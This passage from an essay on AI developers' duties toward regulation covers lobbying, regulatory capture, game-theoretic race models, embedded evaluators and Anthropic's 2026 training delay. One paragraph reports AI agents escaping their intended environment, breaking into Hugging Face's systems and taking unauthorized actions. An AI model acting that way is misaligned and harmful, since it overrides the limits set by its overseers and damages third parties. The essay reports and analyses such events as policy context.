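Collins adds that the idea of a fair share makes sense only within a group that can make decisions and assign roles, such as an airline. Frontier developers are not such a group. Nobody has divided a duty among them, so in her view there is no slack to take up, and we should ask instead how much morality can demand of each company. On that view, the $10 million share in the example is only a convenient benchmark.

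She thinks companies or people can acquire further duties by exchanging commitments. If several parties commit to one another to pursue a permissible end, and one of them causes harm while pursuing it reasonably, the others must help repair it. This applies when no individual wrongdoing explains the harm. Suppose six developers promise one another to use a common safety test, and one of them releases a model that the test wrongly passed. If the model causes harm, the other five would owe part of the compensation. They would owe nothing under this principle if the developer had ignored obvious warning signs, because it would have acted unreasonably.

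### Advocating a rule one does not yet follow

A company that asks for a law requiring outside tests before every release, while releasing its own models without them, looks like a hypocrite. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a similar question about wealthy people who believe that justice requires a much more equal society but don't give their own money away. Many of them say redistribution is a job for the state.

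Cohen discusses an argument by Thomas Nagel that supports binding rules. Nagel thought it could be reasonable to make everyone contribute through taxes, yet unreasonable to insist that people give the same amount voluntarily. A tax does not require people to keep deciding to give, and most people accept it without feeling wronged. Similarly, a company's managers would have to defend a voluntary delay to investors every month, but would not have to keep defending one required by law.

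Companies in a race can also reply that the rule is meant to bind everyone. Young gives the standard justification for labour laws, which is that they let decent employers treat workers well without being undersold by less scrupulous ones. An employer can consistently want such a law while doubting that its business would survive if it alone raised wages. In the same way, a firm that asks for a speed limit wants both firms to be Careful, and has never claimed that it should be Careful alone. But the firm would be inconsistent if it asked for the limit and then sought an exemption.

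This reply holds for requirements that protect people only if all the companies comply. A limit on the speed of the race is largely of this kind. But other requirements do good even if only one company follows them. A developer that lets outsiders test its models for biological dangers, or protects employees who report safety problems, makes the public safer from its own models whatever other developers do. A developer that wants these measures in law should normally adopt them now, unless the burden would be unbearable. Cohen considered the excuse that one person's gift is a drop in the ocean, and pointed out that the gift can matter a great deal to those who receive it.

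His question is also harder for a developer to answer than for the rich egalitarian. The egalitarian keeps money that she thinks others should have, but she may have harmed nobody by earning it. A developer that thinks the race is dangerous adds to that danger by competing, so it needs a better reason to continue than the lack of a law requiring it to stop.

A developer can say that it doesn't know how to follow a rule only while the rule's requirements are unsettled. Kahn's point about fair shares gives this excuse some support, and AI has no agreed figure like the two tonnes of carbon dioxide a year that Bourban cites as a sustainable amount for one person. But a company that has helped write a specific test into a bill knows what the test is and could start running it the next day.

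## The case against developers shaping the rules

Some critics think AI companies should have little or no part in lawmaking because nobody elected them. A company that writes a safety test into a bill, for example, is choosing the test the law will use. Other critics expect companies to write rules that mainly keep out competitors. A separate objection is that binding rules on AI would do more harm than good, so none would be worth supporting.

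### Unequal influence

Citizens of a democracy should have roughly equal influence over its laws. Rawls held that political liberties must have a "fair value", meaning that everyone has a fair chance to hold office and influence elections, whatever their wealth. The head of an AI company can call a senator, pay lobbyists to follow a bill line by line, and help fund the senator's opponent. Most voters can't do any of these things. Major AI companies spent much more on lobbyists in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a report from POGO, a group that monitors the US government.

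The objection applies even when the cause is good. Suppose a company's lobbying secures an excellent safety law that would otherwise have failed. The public is safer, but the law passed because the company wanted it, and the same influence could have secured a bad law. The philosopher Pierre-Yves Néron explains the worry using Ronald Dworkin's three requirements for a democracy: citizens must be able to deliberate together, the people must ultimately be in charge, and everyone must have an equal opportunity to take part. On Dworkin's view, large sums of corporate money damage equality between citizens even if no politician does a favour in return.

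Bennett (2022), in *Managerial Discretion, Market Failure and Democracy*, starts from Milton Friedman's objection that a manager who pursues a social purpose is in effect an unelected civil servant. Friedman concluded that managers should stick to making profits. Bennett thinks this asks too little of them, but he shares the worry, because an aim as vague as "the public good" leaves managers to settle moral questions that democracies normally settle by vote. Bennett writes about how managers run their companies, but lobbying raises the same problem. A chief executive who campaigns for a limit on AI has already decided how much risk is acceptable and how much medical progress is worth giving up to avoid it.

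However, a company that delays a model on its own makes the same judgement, and the public has even less say in it. If the company asks Congress to set the limit, it offers to give up some of its discretion. Bennett's argument therefore favours seeking a binding rule over relying on private restraint, as long as the legislature really decides what the rule contains. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports Amodei's similar view that a small group of AI leaders, including himself, should not be in charge of the technology's future.

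This answers the complaint about discretion, but the company still has more influence than a citizen. Developers can reply that their silence would not restore equality, because their rivals would keep lobbying. Néron gives the example of the Global Climate Coalition, a group of mainly American oil, coal and car companies that tried to discredit climate scientists and fought the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. When companies that favoured the treaty said nothing, legislators heard mostly from the coalition. James Madison, one of the framers of the US Constitution, thought a democracy stays healthy when many interest groups check one another.

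Madison's argument works only where the companies disagree. AI developers might disagree about a speed limit and still share an interest in paying as little as possible to people their products harm. On that subject, more lobbying by all of them would make it harder for anyone else to be heard. The reply therefore excuses lobbying to counter rivals, but not lobbying in general.

Developers can also point out that they know things legislators need to know. Néron, who extends Heath's market failures approach to politics, agrees. He holds that companies have an obligation to help correct failures in their own industry, at least as experts and providers of information, because a government could hardly write good technical rules without them. This reply succeeds, but it justifies only providing information, and a company's test results are just as useful to a senator if the company has never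 paid for election advertisements.

Dobson (2016), a professional lobbyist, goes further in her thesis *The Ethics of Corporate Lobbying* and argues that companies have a moral duty to lobby responsibly. She bases this on the claim that a corporation is a type of moral person, with political rights similar to a human being's. Someone worried about equality will reject this claim, since a company's staff and shareholders can already vote, and giving the company political rights too would count them twice. But if a developer owes people protection from a danger it helps to create, that duty doesn't depend on the developer having political rights.

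### Rules that keep competitors out

*Regulatory capture* occurs when regulated firms shape regulation to serve their own interests. According to The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), American airlines captured the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major long-distance airline in 40 years. Adam Smith warned in the eighteenth century that merchants always have an interest in narrowing the competition.

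A safety rule can reduce competition even if it treats every company alike. Suppose a rule requires tests and paperwork that cost each AI company $10 million a year. A leading company with revenue of $10 billion pays a thousandth of its revenue. A start-up with a yearly profit of $5 million would lose $5 million a year instead, so it closes. If twenty such start-ups close and the customers of each bring the leader $1 million a year in extra profit, the leader gains $20 million a year from a rule that costs it $10 million. It would have a financial reason to support the rule even if the tests never caught a dangerous model.

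Many commentators think Anthropic supports regulation to hold back competitors. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". The Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) repeats his charge and argues that Anthropic is trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it through measures such as new liability costs, disclosure laws and export bans on chips. Another Examiner column, *Anthropic Armageddon*, argues that Anthropic can hire people to handle complex rules but a ten-person start-up can't. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, made the same point after Amodei went on television to call for regulation. Timothy Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thinks "capture" is the wrong word for rules that big companies initiated.

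Some members of Congress also suspect a power grab, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) in the New York Post. Some critics favor regulation. Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* in the left-leaning New Republic.

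Néron uses an example from Daniel Finn to show what is wrong with such a strategy. In it, universities in the northern United States ask the college sports association to make every ice hockey team practise outdoors on natural ice. The northern teams would win more often, but the rule would not improve hockey. Néron argues that competition permits a company to beat its rivals under the rules, but not to rewrite the rules in order to beat them. We can therefore test any proposed rule by asking whether it would be worth having if its sponsor gained nothing from it.

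Amodei answered the charge in an August 2026 post on X, writing that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that California's SB 53, a transparency law Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold, and that the federal testing Anthropic favours would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.

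In the fixed-cost example, an exemption for companies with revenue below $500 million answers the objection, because all twenty start-ups survive and the leader pays $10 million and gains nothing. But a challenger with revenue of $600 million, the kind of company a leader has most reason to fear, would still pay the full amount. That is about 1.7% of its revenue, compared with 0.1% of the leader's. An exemption for small developers may also do little for small companies that build on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that if a rule stops larger companies from releasing such models, the small ones may have to buy access from a company like Anthropic. Amodei says the right rules would leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks.

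A speed limit on AI development can help or hurt the leading company, depending on how the law defines it. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a challenger's scores 80. If the law lets each gain 10 points a year, the leader is still 20 points ahead after two years. If the law holds only the leader to 10 points a year and the challenger gains 20, both reach 120 after two years. Amodei said in August that Anthropic preferred the second kind of limit, and that it would hurt the frontier companies' business interests. A month later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that companies lose less by slowing together than by slowing alone. Still, a legislator deciding how far to trust Anthropic's advice would want to know which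 description is right.

Critics who accuse Anthropic of fearmongering also have to explain why a company would frighten people just before asking them to buy its shares. In October 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno complained that Amodei was inviting Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning that its product could lead to their extinction (Stan, *'Panic-inducing'*, 2026). This is only weak evidence that the warnings are sincere, because warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted accusations of this kind.

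Even a rule that strengthens the leader may be worth having. Bennett discusses oil cartels, which kept prices above the competitive level. That is normally bad for the public, but high prices also led people to burn less oil, which reduced the damage to the climate. The result would probably have been worse if the producers had competed honestly. Likewise, a rule that left fewer AI companies might raise prices and slow the race, and the public could gain more from added safety than it lost from reduced competition.

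Amodei also argues that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because companies with more computing power can build better models. He compares fair institutions to courts, which can seem elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. If he is right about computing power, the critics can't assume that an unregulated market would stay open to small companies. But the comparison with courts counts against giving Anthropic a large role in shaping the rules, since a court protects people only if the most powerful party does not write the law or choose the judge.

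So the objection about regulatory capture shows that a leading company should not decide the details of binding rules for AI, particularly the thresholds that determine which competitors a rule covers, but it doesn't show that AI should go without such rules.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, replied to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and he agrees that commercial incentives make the risks of AI worse. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and Anthropic will revise them whenever they get in its way. He concludes that the industry should not shape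 its own regulation, even if its leaders have good intentions.

Karpf's best example is the proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the AI companies or their investors pay them well, they depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth of what the company's engineers earn, they will eventually apply for engineering jobs there. Karpf thinks the result would resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

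Karpf overstates his case when he says that Amodei wants us to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei modelled this system on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft, and asked for protections against political favouritism. His September essay also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Karpf's worry about pay still applies, however, because the June proposal would let private organisations do the testing under government inspection. A law that adopts this model needs to specify who chooses the evaluators and who funds their salaries.

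Karpf's argument is also compatible with a duty to support rules. He wants the government to regulate AI companies more aggressively, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold them liable for harm. A developer could accept Karpf's whole argument about who should write the rules and still have a duty to support a regulator it did not design. A company that backed stricter liability it had not proposed and did not want would give its critics better evidence of good faith than another essay could. Amodei's second set of proposals got a cold reception outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

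### Whether there is a rule worth supporting

People can die if a safety rule delays something useful. Amodei, who wants AI to speed up medical research, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The two-firm example shows how this could count against a rule. The rule lowers the risk of disaster from 10% to 2%. Suppose it also causes a six-month delay in medical advances that would save 200,000 lives a year, so 100,000 more people die. If the disaster would kill a million people, lowering the risk saves 80,000 lives on average, fewer than are lost to the delay, and the rule does more harm than good. If the disaster would kill ten million, lowering the risk saves 800,000 lives on average, and the rule does much more good than harm. People who disagree about regulating AI often disagree about numbers like these, which nobody can measure.

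Legislators may also choose the wrong requirements. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs, and that the effects of a technology can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Drawing on Anthropic's own safety policy, he writes that with a fixed list of requirements, the company could easily spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can revise its own list, but a law is much harder to change, so its requirements may become obsolete. Legislators could let a regulator update the tests, but this would give the industry more opportunities to influence the regulator.

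Sacks objected to Amodei's idea, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their long waits. He predicted that companies would have to wait for approval of their models and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. A national rule, like one company's restraint, could even raise the total risk if a less careful foreign developer took over most of the work that American companies gave up.

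In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Fortune's AI editor Jeremy Kahn (2026) replied that San Francisco has food safety rules and more than 3,000 restaurants. Most people also accept driving licences and vehicle inspections. He noted that China already has stricter laws than the United States on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content, and that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

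These examples show that an industry can have safety rules and plenty of competition, but they are less convincing when the competition is with China. A restaurant in San Francisco doesn't lose its customers to one in Shanghai when an inspector closes it for a week, and a labelling law does little to slow the training of a more powerful model. Amodei proposes combining slower development with export controls on advanced chips, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. That might work, but it depends on the controls, and *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* cites export bans as evidence that Anthropic is trying to hold back competitors.

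The objection can justify rejecting a particular bill. But to prove that developers have no binding rule to support, critics would have to show that every feasible rule does more harm than good. Even a simple requirement to report serious accidents would have to fail that test, though it delays no medicine and gives China no obvious advantage. Amodei says Anthropic supported this kind of law in 2025, when the risks were less clear, and asked for binding tests only once there was better evidence of danger. A critic who thinks Anthropic asked for tests too early can still support mandatory reporting.

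### Evidence, endorsements, drafts and donations

Even if these objections hold, developers still have a duty not to obstruct a rule that is better than none, and a duty not to mislead the people deciding on it. Fulfilling these duties gives a developer no advantage over smaller companies. Misleading the public also does lasting damage. Bennett describes businesses that paid for "astroturf" groups, which pretend to be movements of ordinary citizens, and then dismissed real public opposition as unrepresentative. He thinks managers should look to public debate for guidance, so they must at least not spoil it.

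Some ways for a developer to do more are much easier to defend than others. The easiest is supplying evidence, such as test results and accident reports. The developer should send the same evidence to supporters and opponents of a bill, include results that embarrass it, and disclose when it has paid for research. Details that could help an attacker can go to officials in confidence.

When a developer endorses a bill, it lends the bill its reputation. It should be candid about its own interest in the bill, since a legislator can allow for a bias only if she knows about it. In the fixed-cost example, the leader should say that the rule would cost it $10 million a year and probably close twenty competitors. If it mentions only the safety benefits, the legislator will get the wrong impression even if everything it says is true.

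Drafting a bill is more troubling, because the drafter chooses the definitions and thresholds. A developer that offers a draft should publish it under its own name and explain which competitors fall above and below each threshold. It should defer to elected representatives on the content. If they reduce the leading developer's advantage or add a liability rule the drafter dislikes, the drafter should keep supporting the bill as long as it is still better than none. Withdrawing support at that point would give people reason to think the drafter mainly wanted the advantage.

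Funding candidates is the hardest to justify. Legislators learn nothing from a donation about whether a rule is good, and the donation helps elect someone who will vote on many other subjects, so the political equality objection applies fully. Disclosure helps only if it covers individuals' donations as well as companies'. Néron cites Adam Bonica's finding that at least 83% of Fortune 500 executives and directors had made political donations.

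Developers usually defend their political spending by saying that rivals are funding the other side, as they were in the contest over AI in 2026. But if each side spends $50 million and the two campaigns cancel out, the result is the same as if neither had spent anything, except that the candidates have learned to listen to AI companies. This is also a collective action problem. A developer that says it must spend because its rivals do should also support a binding limit on political spending that applies to all of them.

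## Whether one firm's restraint changes the outcome

Johnson thought that restraint by one herder would achieve nothing, while Hourdequin expected other people to notice it and respond. With AI developers, much depends on what rivals do when one company slows down. Economists have modelled when rivals in the race would slow down too, and the conduct of several companies in 2026 gives some evidence about whether they do.

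### Why firms that fear disaster still race

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Being first is worth a great deal, but a catastrophe would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it.

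When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once the market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI first without a catastrophe, and every firm loses 60 if there is a catastrophe, including any that stayed out of the race. If two firms race, each has a 50% chance of being first and the chance of catastrophe is 30%, so each expects 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 60, or 17. If four firms race, each has a 25% chance of being first and the chance of catastrophe is 50%, so each expects 0.25 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60, or −17.5. All four would prefer that nobody raced. But if one firm drops out and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 45%, that firm expects −0.45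 × 60, or −27, so it does better by staying in the race.

Dziuda gave the same explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. She said a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they are in the market, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This is a good commercial reason to race, but it doesn't make restraint useless. In the example, the firm that drops out loses 9.5 but lowers everyone's risk by five percentage points. Under a duty of restraint, the firm would be expected to accept that loss for the sake of the public.

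The model also gives some support to Hourdequin. If one firm can convincingly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In the original two-firm example, by contrast, a firm can only be Careful or Fast, and Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the newer model, a firm chooses how much to spend on speed, and it presumably needs less speed to stay ahead of a slower rival.

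But the commitment has to be convincing, and a binding rule is more convincing than a promise a company can revise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because common limits reduce the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety to keep up. In the four-firm example, a rule that stopped the race would be worth 17.5 to every firm. A company can therefore warn about AI, spend billions on building it and ask for regulation, all in its own interest. This makes a campaign for rules weaker evidence of good character, but it makes the duty to support rules easier to defend, since a firm that would gain from a rule can hardly complain that supporting it is too great a burden.

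Some of the paper's other results would suit a leading company. Consolidating the industry can improve welfare, and Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but where there are few firms it may also make AGI safer, because they can spend more on safety. A legislator who hears these arguments from the market leader has the usual reasons to suspect regulatory capture.

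### How much caution a leader can afford

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, shows more exactly when restraint backfires. Teams differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, for *enmity*, measures how much a team minds losing.

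Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level slightly below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is worth about *s* − 0.2 to the follower and staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the follower stays behind as long as *s* is no more than 0.2/*e*.

If *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being overtaken, and at 0.4 the risk of disaster is 60%. If it chooses 0.5 instead, the follower overtakes it with a safety level of about 0.3, and the risk rises to about 70%. The leader's restraint therefore makes the race safer up to a limit, beyond which it increases the risk. This is a mathematical form of the replaceability defence, but it does not justify a leader in being less careful than its lead allows.

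The limit also depends on *e*, which measures how much the follower minds losing. If *e* falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends this model to include a promise by developers to give away part of any enormous profits. Such a promise can make a race safer without anyone slowing down first, because it reduces the gain from winning.

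Later models follow a race over many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), firms need a certain number of rounds to win, and those that skip safety precautions move faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. The chance of a setback is proportional to how often a firm skips the precautions, so if it is 60% for a firm that always skips them, it is 30% for one that skips them half the time. The model is *evolutionary*, meaning that firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. When a race is short, firms that ignore safety win, which harms society. Restraint spreads in a model like this only if it is profitable, so few firms will copy a careful company that loses money.

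*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a bleaker model, in which no danger is large enough to make firms wait, though many people expect otherwise. The catastrophe appears in the same way in every player's payoff, so it cancels out when a firm compares waiting with deploying.

In the two-firm example, one firm's caution lowers the risk, so a firm that gives enough weight to a disaster chooses to be Careful. The bleak result follows only if a firm cannot change the risk by itself, and the two sides disagree about whether it can.

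In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that one firm's decision to stop can lead its rival to stop too, provided the rival sees it. After its rival stops, a firm continues only while the yearly percentage gain in profits from further progress exceeds the yearly risk that this progress causes a disaster. If progress would raise profits by 8% a year, the firm continues when the risk is 5% and stops once it reaches 8%. If each firm can immediately see what the other does, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will want to stop as well.

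This effect is weaker when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If firms learn quickly enough, both still stop eventually, and the distance they overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay. But learning faster may also make each firm prefer to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first.

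Armstrong and his co-authors had found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. The two results are compatible because a follower that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much safety to sacrifice, but a follower has less reason to sacrifice any if it knows the leader has stopped. A company that wants its restraint to influence others should therefore make that restraint easy to verify, but it doesn't need to publish everything its models can do.

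In Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is also permanent. A company that only delays a training run for a few weeks gives its rivals much less reason to follow.

### How much influence racing would have to bring

Some developers may race because they expect a leading company to have more influence over legislation. In the two-firm example, if the law has a 10% chance of passing when the firm holds back while campaigning, racing is better only if it more than triples that chance, to above 32.5%.

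In general, racing must raise the law's chance of passing by more than 25 percentage points multiplied by 1 − *h*, the chance that the law would fail if the firm held back. The threshold is 22.5 points when *h* is 10%, but only 2.5 points when *h* is 90%. So the argument for racing to gain influence is weakest early in a campaign, when the law is still unlikely to pass, although that is when a company is most likely to say it needs the influence.

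The example leaves out how the rival responds and how long the law takes. The table keeps *h* at 10% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Expected risk if the firm holds back | Racing is better only if *r* is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 32.5% |
| If no law passes, there is a 20% chance that the rival follows the firm's example | 6.3% | 46% |
| The rival takes over most of the work, so that holding back without a law lowers the risk only to 9.5% | 8.75% | about 16% |
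| The law takes effect halfway through the race | 7.7% | 57.5% |

The last row assumes that the risk builds up evenly. If the firm races until the law arrives, half of the 10% risk has already been incurred, and the law can reduce only the other half, so the total is 6% rather than 2%. A firm that expects Congress to be slow therefore has more reason to hold back in the meantime.

If the rival would take over *all* the work just as dangerously, holding back would achieve nothing, and any gain in influence would justify racing. So for people who care only about results, the disagreement between Johnson and his critics is about numbers.

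Other omissions are harder to put in a table. The leading company may use its influence to get a weak law passed, which would not bring the risk down to 2%. Slower progress also delays medical treatments. Each campaign happens only once, so nobody can observe *r* and *h*, and a company has to estimate them itself.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei believes that careful conduct does spread from one company to others. In his September essay, he described the aim as getting AI companies to compete on safety. In the follow-up essay, he writes that other companies can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and that its risk analyses can help the public oversee the industry. His most specific claim is about candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that once a few have done so, those companies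 almost always become much more interested in the practice.

This mechanism is plausible, because frontier developers compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. It also fits the evolutionary models, since the careful company benefits from being careful. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice influenced them. His main objection is that Anthropic's progress also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei himself writes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep some of its influence while speeding up the race less.

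Embedded evaluators provide a better test, because we can follow one practice from company to company. Amodei committed Anthropic to using them on 12 September 2026. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that other industry leaders endorsed his call for pacing the same day, although Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Sam Altman went further and pledged that OpenAI would bring in evaluators on the same terms.

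The two companies then carried out their pledges differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them was Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its six-person team will spend four months inside OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". OpenAI has agreed that the team can tell the public about the limits of its work.

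Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge. They also fall short of what independent researchers had recommended. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, the AI governance research group GovAI called for continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months.

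Altman's pledge is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's example had some effect, since he made it in response to Amodei's, on the same day and in much the same terms. The evidence that the example affected what OpenAI did is weaker. As Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, whose signatories had promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord might have produced similar agreements even if Anthropic had done nothing. Or Anthropic's example might have influenced the accord, in which case its restraint spread with the government's help. The order of events is consistent with both explanations.

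Embedding evaluators also barely weakens a developer's competitive position, because a company can give six outsiders access to its systems and keep training models at full speed. Even if Anthropic persuaded OpenAI to embed evaluators too, we would learn little about whether rivals would copy a delay of months.

In a similar case earlier in the year, both companies gave up more by pausing some of their work. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Each company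 had just had an accident, which is enough to explain its pause, so the two pauses don't show that one company followed the other. The pauses also didn't end the race. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), both companies slowed or paused some of their training and releases, but neither was stopping.

### The delay of November 2026

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a clearer case of restraint, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's *pretraining* (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas,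 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and related projects.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial relative to a lead that short. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up about half of its lead.

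The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that Anthropic's delay in pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This addresses the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress he expects, it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by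 about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would delay that by 84 days if all research stopped during each wait, but the delay would be shorter because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

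A binding rule of the same kind would not achieve much more. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least at first. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, which is less than the extra year or two whose benefits Amodei described in September. The small effect is therefore largely due to how the waiting period works, and only partly due to one company observing it alone. Someone who prefers binding rules to voluntary restraint would still need to find a rule that slows the race enough.

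These forecasts cover only when superintelligence arrives. If the six weeks make the new model better aligned or harder to steal, the public is safer even if superintelligence arrives on the same day. A thief could pass stolen weights to a less careful developer, so better security also helps keep the lead where Anthropic thinks it should be. Nobody has published an estimate of these benefits, and they may well be larger than the benefit of two or three extra days.

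The delay's effect on other companies depends on whether they believe it is real. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle if the company were using the announcement as cover. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like access, might be able to confirm that a training run has not started. That would give rivals the kind of evidence that restraint requires in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

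A delay is also more convincing if it is costly, and investors do not seem to have regarded this one as a disaster. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because investors were reacting to the whole essay and perhaps to other news. But if investors were right, the delay was less of a sacrifice than Amodei implied, and other companies could afford one too.

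OpenAI published its own call for shared limits on the same day, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, presents it as echoing Amodei's call for guardrails. But OpenAI's chief scientist had already called for industry-wide limits earlier in November, so the company probably didn't get the idea from Anthropic's delay. It would be stronger evidence of influence if a rival postponed its own training run without having had an accident, but by early December it was too soon to know whether any would.

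### Moonshot's missing training data

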